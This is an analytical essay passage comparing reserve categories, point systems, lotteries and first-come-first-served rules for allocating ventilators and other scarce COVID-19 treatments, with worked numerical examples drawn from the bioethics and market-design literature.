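1. More than one value should influence who gets a ventilator.
2. These values have no common scale.
3. With a single list, a committee has to put them on one scale anyway, or rank them strictly, so that a lower value only breaks ties left by a higher one.
4. With separate categories, the committee doesn't have to do either.

### Whether several values matter

Saving more lives is the least disputed value. Wasserman, Persad and Millum (2020), in *Setting priorities fairly in response to Covid-19*, note that many ethical theories support it. Even the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who questioned whether there is a duty to save the larger number, thought a group's larger size was a good reason to help it rather than a smaller one. Wasserman, Persad and Millum think reasonable people can disagree about how much priority to give the worst off, and whether to give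 health workers any. They would give "primary weight" to the chance of surviving the current illness. A reserve system can do this if most of the ventilators are in a category ranked by survival.

Bioethics Today's *Pandemic Justice* rejects the first step for intensive care. It argues that different medical settings call for different principles, such as urgency in an emergency room and priority for the worse off when choosing where to build a clinic. For intensive-care beds, its principle is to avoid the worst outcome. It argues that doctors should identify the few patients least likely to survive and withhold scarce treatment from them, without ranking everyone else.

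This works only when a few patients have to go without a ventilator. In the six-ventilator example, a hospital could turn away P9 and P10 as the least likely to survive, but it would still have eight patients for six ventilators. It would need another principle to choose among them, which would reopen the dispute about values.

Another worry is that reserves allow for too many values. Pathak and colleagues aim for what they call informed neutrality, showing a committee how to carry out any reasonable principle without choosing one for it. But the method works just as well for unreasonable principles, so a hospital could create a category for its financial donors as easily as one for nurses.

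Some serious proposals also conflict with each other. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* (2025) discusses treating the sickest first, a principle it connects with the Hippocratic Oath. A category based on this principle would rank patients in roughly the opposite order to one based on survival. The first step therefore supports a category only if there is a good independent reason for the value behind it.

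### Whether the values share a scale

Culotta (2022) defends a single comparative ranking. In her view, the patients with the strongest claims have both the greatest need, because they are young or have had poor health for most of their lives, and the most to gain from treatment. One way to combine need and benefit is to give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, which philosophers call prioritarianism. This puts both on one scale, but somebody has to decide how much extra weight to give.

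Wasserman and colleagues give an example that shows why this is hard. Two people of the same age arrive with severe breathing problems, and one of them has Down syndrome. A hospital that aims only to save the most life-years would put her second, because she probably has a shorter life expectancy. But she has probably also faced more disadvantage, which is a reason to put her first. Who should go first depends on how much weight each consideration gets, and Wasserman and colleagues think people can reasonably disagree about that.

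This disagreement alone is enough to make the argument for reserves. If the values could not be compared at all, a committee would have no reason to reserve 4 ventilators for health workers instead of 40. Culotta's approach also leaves out reciprocity and instrumental value, insofar as it considers only the patient's own need and benefit.

The third step is partly right. Sönmez and colleagues give an example with 100 courses of remdesivir and 200 patients, 80 of them essential workers, the same numbers as in the earlier example of intensive-care beds. Ranking everyone by score gives workers 40 courses, and giving workers absolute priority gives them 80. Reserving 20, 40 or 60 courses for them and allocating those last gives them 52, 64 or 76. The article contrasts this range with the two extremes of a single list. A committee could also get results in between with a single list by adding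 a moderate number of points to workers' scores, but it couldn't know in advance how many courses the workers would get.

### Category sizes and exchange rates

Critics of the fourth step can object that the size of a category also sets a rate of exchange between expected survivors and treated members of that category, even if the committee never writes the rate down. In the original example, a committee that reserves two of six ventilators for health workers and fills them last gives up 0.45 expected survivors to treat two more workers.

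Sönmez and colleagues accept that committees have to weigh values, but argue that category sizes show the result more openly than points do. This is a good reply as long as the committee also publishes the order in which it fills the categories.

The size of a reserve also limits how many patients it can displace. Compared with ranking by survival alone, a reserve of two for a single group displaces at most two patients, whichever order the committee chooses. The size doesn't limit how much lower the replacements' chances of survival can be. If P8 and P9 each had a 5 per cent chance of survival, the same reserve would reduce the expected number of survivors by 1.25 instead of 0.45.

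A fixed point bonus for workers limits how much survival chance the hospital gives up each time a worker displaces another patient, but not how often this happens. A reserve does the reverse. Governments face a similar choice with pollution, where a tax fixes the price of each tonne and a permit scheme fixes the number of tonnes. A committee that mainly fears workers taking the whole supply should fix the number of ventilators reserved for them. If it is more worried about giving ventilators to patients who will die anyway, it should limit the gap in survival chance between the worker and the patient displaced, or admit to the reserve only patients above some minimum chance of survival.

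### What a single list can copy

On any one day, a single list can produce the same result as a reserve. When the officer fills the two-unit reserve last, P1, P2, P3, P4, P8 and P9 get ventilators. The same six patients get ventilators under a list that puts all health workers first, with P2, P4, P8 and P9 served before P1 and P3.

The two methods give different results if P7 and P10 are also health workers. Only workers then get ventilators under the list, which is the outcome Minnesota and New York feared, and the expected number of survivors falls to 3.40. The reserve avoids this outcome because P1 to P4 get the unreserved ventilators and P7 and P8 get the reserved ones, with 4.40 expected survivors.

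But absolute priority is an unusually crude way to rank patients. Suppose the committee adds 0.35 to each worker's estimated chance of survival before ranking everybody. In the original example, P9's 0.40 becomes 0.75, which puts P9 ahead of P5 at 0.70. When P7 and P10 are workers too, P9 just misses out, behind P3 at 0.80. In both cases, the same patients get ventilators under this ranking as under the reserve.

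No fixed list can match the reserve's results every time. Suppose that on a third day P1 and P2 are not ill, so P3 to P10 need the six ventilators, and that P4, P7, P8, P9 and P10 are health workers. Under the reserve, P3 to P6 get the unreserved ventilators and P7 and P8 get the reserved ones. P5 now gets a ventilator and P9 doesn't, the reverse of the original example. Any list has to rank one of these two above the other, so its results must differ from the reserve's on at least one of the days.

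A committee could let the officer change the bonus according to who is waiting, but it would then be running a reserve without publishing its size.

A critic might fault the reserve because which of P5 and P9 lives depends on who else is ill, even though their jobs and chances are the same on both days. The defence is that P9's claim depended partly on how many workers would otherwise be treated. Whether that is a good reason depends on whether the make-up of the treated group matters in itself.

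Ari Ne'eman objects to protocols that favour patients who need fewer resources. In a passage quoted by the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, he accepts that they might save more lives, "but the ranks of the survivors would look very different". He has also argued that disabled people who support such protocols fail to show solidarity with those whose disabilities lower their chances. Wasserman and colleagues reply that a disabled person may feel more solidarity with her family or her congregation, and that nobody should require her to put that group first. Their reply is a reason for caution about any reserve designed on the assumption that a group's members all want the same thing.

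### Lives lost

A reserve that changes who is treated will usually save fewer lives than an accurate ranking of patients by expected survival, although the loss from a modest reserve is probably small. Wasserman and colleagues object to calling this a loss of "efficiency" because the word makes it sound purely economic, when it means that more people die.

Defenders of dividing the supply can reply that ranking patients by chance of survival within each category limits the loss of life, and that states already give up some lives by using broad tiers. This won't persuade someone who thinks survival should always decide, but that person should also object to the tiers.

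Wasserman and colleagues point out that a hospital could also save more disadvantaged patients, with no net loss of life, by favouring them over others with comparable prognoses. Triage scores are too imprecise to distinguish many patients' prognoses, so using this tie-breaker might help substantially. The committee needs a reserve only if it wants to go further or to guarantee disadvantaged patients a minimum share of ventilators.

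Persad has defended both evidence-based triage and reserves. These positions are compatible because a committee can use medical evidence to rank patients in every category and still decide that survival should not determine every allocation.

### Equal treatment

Suppose two patients have the same chance of survival, and the officer gives a reserved ventilator to one because she is a health worker. The other may complain that the hospital treated them differently because she belongs to a group. Wasserman and colleagues describe a similar objection to any priority based on a person's role, and cite a 1987 article by Edmund Pellegrino, a physician and ethicist. They suggest that the objection rests on an intuition that hospitals should be neutral, and say it remains to be seen whether anyone can turn that intuition into a clear argument.

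White and his colleague Bernard Lo stated a more precise principle when they criticised rules that exclude whole groups. In a passage that Pathak, Persad and colleagues quote, they say such rules apply extra criteria to some patients without explaining what makes those patients ethically different. By that standard, a reserve for health workers is fair if the risk they took is a good reason for priority. A reserve for a category whose members have nothing relevant in common would be unfair.

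Supporters of reserves based on disadvantage usually reply that judging everyone by the same prognosis criteria isn't neutral to begin with. *COVID-19 double jeopardy* reports death rates in minority groups 1.9 to 2.4 times as high as in the rest of the population, and argues that ranking patients by likely benefit can make this disparity worse.

Wasserman and colleagues see a dilemma. Hospitals that take patients "as they find them" may preserve an existing injustice, but if triage teams tried to judge which patients had received too little care in the past, or whose illnesses were beyond their control, the results would be biased and arbitrary. One solution Wasserman and colleagues discuss is to send more ventilators and staff to deprived areas. They describe a reserve based on address as a "virtual" version of this, since no machines have to move, and the triage officer only has to check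 where a patient lives.

They also think that simply favouring younger patients might reduce some disparities, because younger Americans are more likely to be poor or to belong to a minority. The simulation in Rochester, New York, supports this, since Black and Hispanic patients gained most from the rules that used age. A single list that uses age can therefore achieve some of what people want from a reserve, though not for older patients in the same communities.

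### Explaining the rule

Sönmez and colleagues want the public to help choose the categories and their sizes, and experts to choose the order in which to fill them. This division of labour is questionable because the order alone can determine whether workers get any extra courses.

Most people overlook the order in which reserve categories are filled, so a planner could exploit it. Pathak, Persad and colleagues admit that the officials who adopt reserves often misunderstand them. Sönmez and colleagues recommend having few categories and matching the order to the purpose of each, but this helps only if outsiders can check that the experts have done so.

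A point system is easier to carry out than a reserve system but no easier to understand. A family can add up a patient's points, but neither the family nor the committee can tell from the points table how many health workers or disabled patients the system will favour.

MIT News' *Who gets ventilator priority?* (2020) raises the possibility of making the categories exclusive. Health workers could then receive only the units reserved for them, and the order in which the categories were filled would make no difference. But the reserve would also limit how many workers could be treated. With 20 courses for the 80 workers and 80 courses for the other 120 patients, a worker would have a 25 per cent chance of treatment and anyone else a 67 per cent chance. To avoid harming the workers, the committee would have to predict how many of them would fall ill.

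### Patients at the bottom of every ranking

In the original example, P10 is not a health worker and ranks last in both categories. Dividing the supply in two does not help P10, who would need a category that ranked patients by some other criterion.

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, studied the same problem in public services such as housing. They compare two ways of dividing B units among separate groups. Under strict ranking, an agency serves the top group completely before it moves to the next, so every group below the point where the units run out has no chance. Under a weighted split, group i gets a fixed share of the units, and each of its n_i members has the chance

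P_i = min(1, w_i B / (n_i Σ_j w_j))

where w_i is the group's weight. As long as every weight is above zero, everybody has some chance.

Moon and Guha also show that strict ranking can produce very large relative gaps when units are scarce. If 40 per cent of one population and 1 per cent of another get a unit, members of the first are 40 times as likely to get one. If a slightly larger budget raises both figures by one percentage point, the ratio falls to about 20, although the absolute gap is still 39 points. They argue that people waiting for help may notice the ratio more than the absolute gap.

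They illustrate this with data from October 2024 on people in the shelters of a large North American city. If families had priority over single adults and only 5 per cent of people could get housing, 5.5 per cent of refugees and 4.4 per cent of others would be housed, because a larger share of refugees are in families. Refugees would have a 26 per cent higher chance of being housed. If families got 70 per cent of the places and single adults 30 per cent, the difference would fall to 13 per cent.

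A weighted split is a simple hard reserve with exclusive categories and a lottery within each one. Moon and Guha's result that nobody is shut out depends on the lottery. If a hospital instead ranks patients within each category by SOFA score, every group can receive ventilators while the sickest members of each group still have no chance. The findings are therefore a good argument for dividing the supply to protect groups, but not to protect individuals.

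For individuals, Sönmez and colleagues suggest a small category of units allocated at random among all patients who could benefit. The table shows how this would affect P10 in the six-ventilator example, without a reserve for health workers.

| Rule | P10's chance of a ventilator | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|
| All six by the baseline order | 0% | 4.65 |
| Two by lottery, then four by the baseline order | 20% | 4.48 |
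| Four by the baseline order, then two by lottery | 33% | 4.35 |
| All six by lottery | 60% | 3.87 |

The order also matters for a lottery category. If the officer holds the lottery first, some winners are patients who would have been treated anyway, so the hospital loses fewer expected survivors, but P10 has a smaller chance of being treated.

P10 has only a 30 per cent chance of survival with a ventilator, so a 20 per cent chance of getting one means a 6 per cent chance of living. The category's main value may be that nobody is told they have been ruled out. Pathak, Persad and colleagues quote a British researcher who studied the 2009 flu pandemic and warned that excluding a group leaves "a society at war with itself". A 6 per cent chance is unlikely to prevent this by itself, but the hospital could at least say truthfully that it had not excluded anybody.

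### Lotteries and first come, first served

Some critics would rather not rank patients by prognosis at all. Bagenstos (2020), in *May Hospitals Withhold Ventilators from COVID-19 Patients with Pre-Existing Disabilities?*, argues that hospitals may decide on grounds unrelated to disability and use a lottery when those grounds don't settle the matter. He considers this fairer and more democratically legitimate than placing the burden on disabled people, who have less access than others to the political processes that shape rationing policies.

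This argument also counts against reserves. A committee has to set the size of each category, often by negotiation, and a well-organised profession may do better in that negotiation than disabled people or residents of poor areas. A full lottery avoids the negotiation, but as the table shows, far more people would die under it than under a small reserve, and many of them would be disabled.

Ne'eman prefers first come, first served for everyone whom treatment could help, including people who would need a ventilator for longer. *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic* classes this rule with lotteries as egalitarian, but only a lottery gives patients equal chances. According to *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, Persad and two colleagues, in an earlier survey of allocation principles, accepted lotteries as fair but rejected first-come, first-served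 waiting lists, which they thought favoured the well-off and were open to corruption.

Wasserman and colleagues argue that first come, first served would be worse for disabled people overall than trying to save the most lives, because fewer people would survive in total and disabled people would be unlikely to reach the front of the queue. The point about total survival is sound for disabled people whose chances of survival are about average but, as Wasserman and colleagues acknowledge, not for those whose disabilities lower their chances. The claim about the queue is plausible, though they give no figures for who arrives first. They add that a good protocol assesses each patient individually, so someone with cystic fibrosis whose lungs work better than average would not lose priority because of the diagnosis.

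As a possible compromise, Pathak, Persad and colleagues offer an open category, in which some units are available to everybody regardless of expected benefit. Ne'eman would have reason to refuse, because he treats non-discrimination as an end in itself. If it is wrong to rank disabled patients lower because of their prognosis, it is still wrong when the hospital does so for only 90 per cent of its ventilators. A reserve is much more useful when people are willing to satisfy each aim in part, as with rewarding service and saving lives, than when one side thinks the other's criterion should not be used at all.

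First come, first served has one practical advantage over every other rule. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (2023) notes that it needs little or no infrastructure or oversight, and that some form of it is already the default. If a committee can't agree on its categories before a surge, patients will probably get ventilators in the order they arrive, and nobody will have to justify who was left out.
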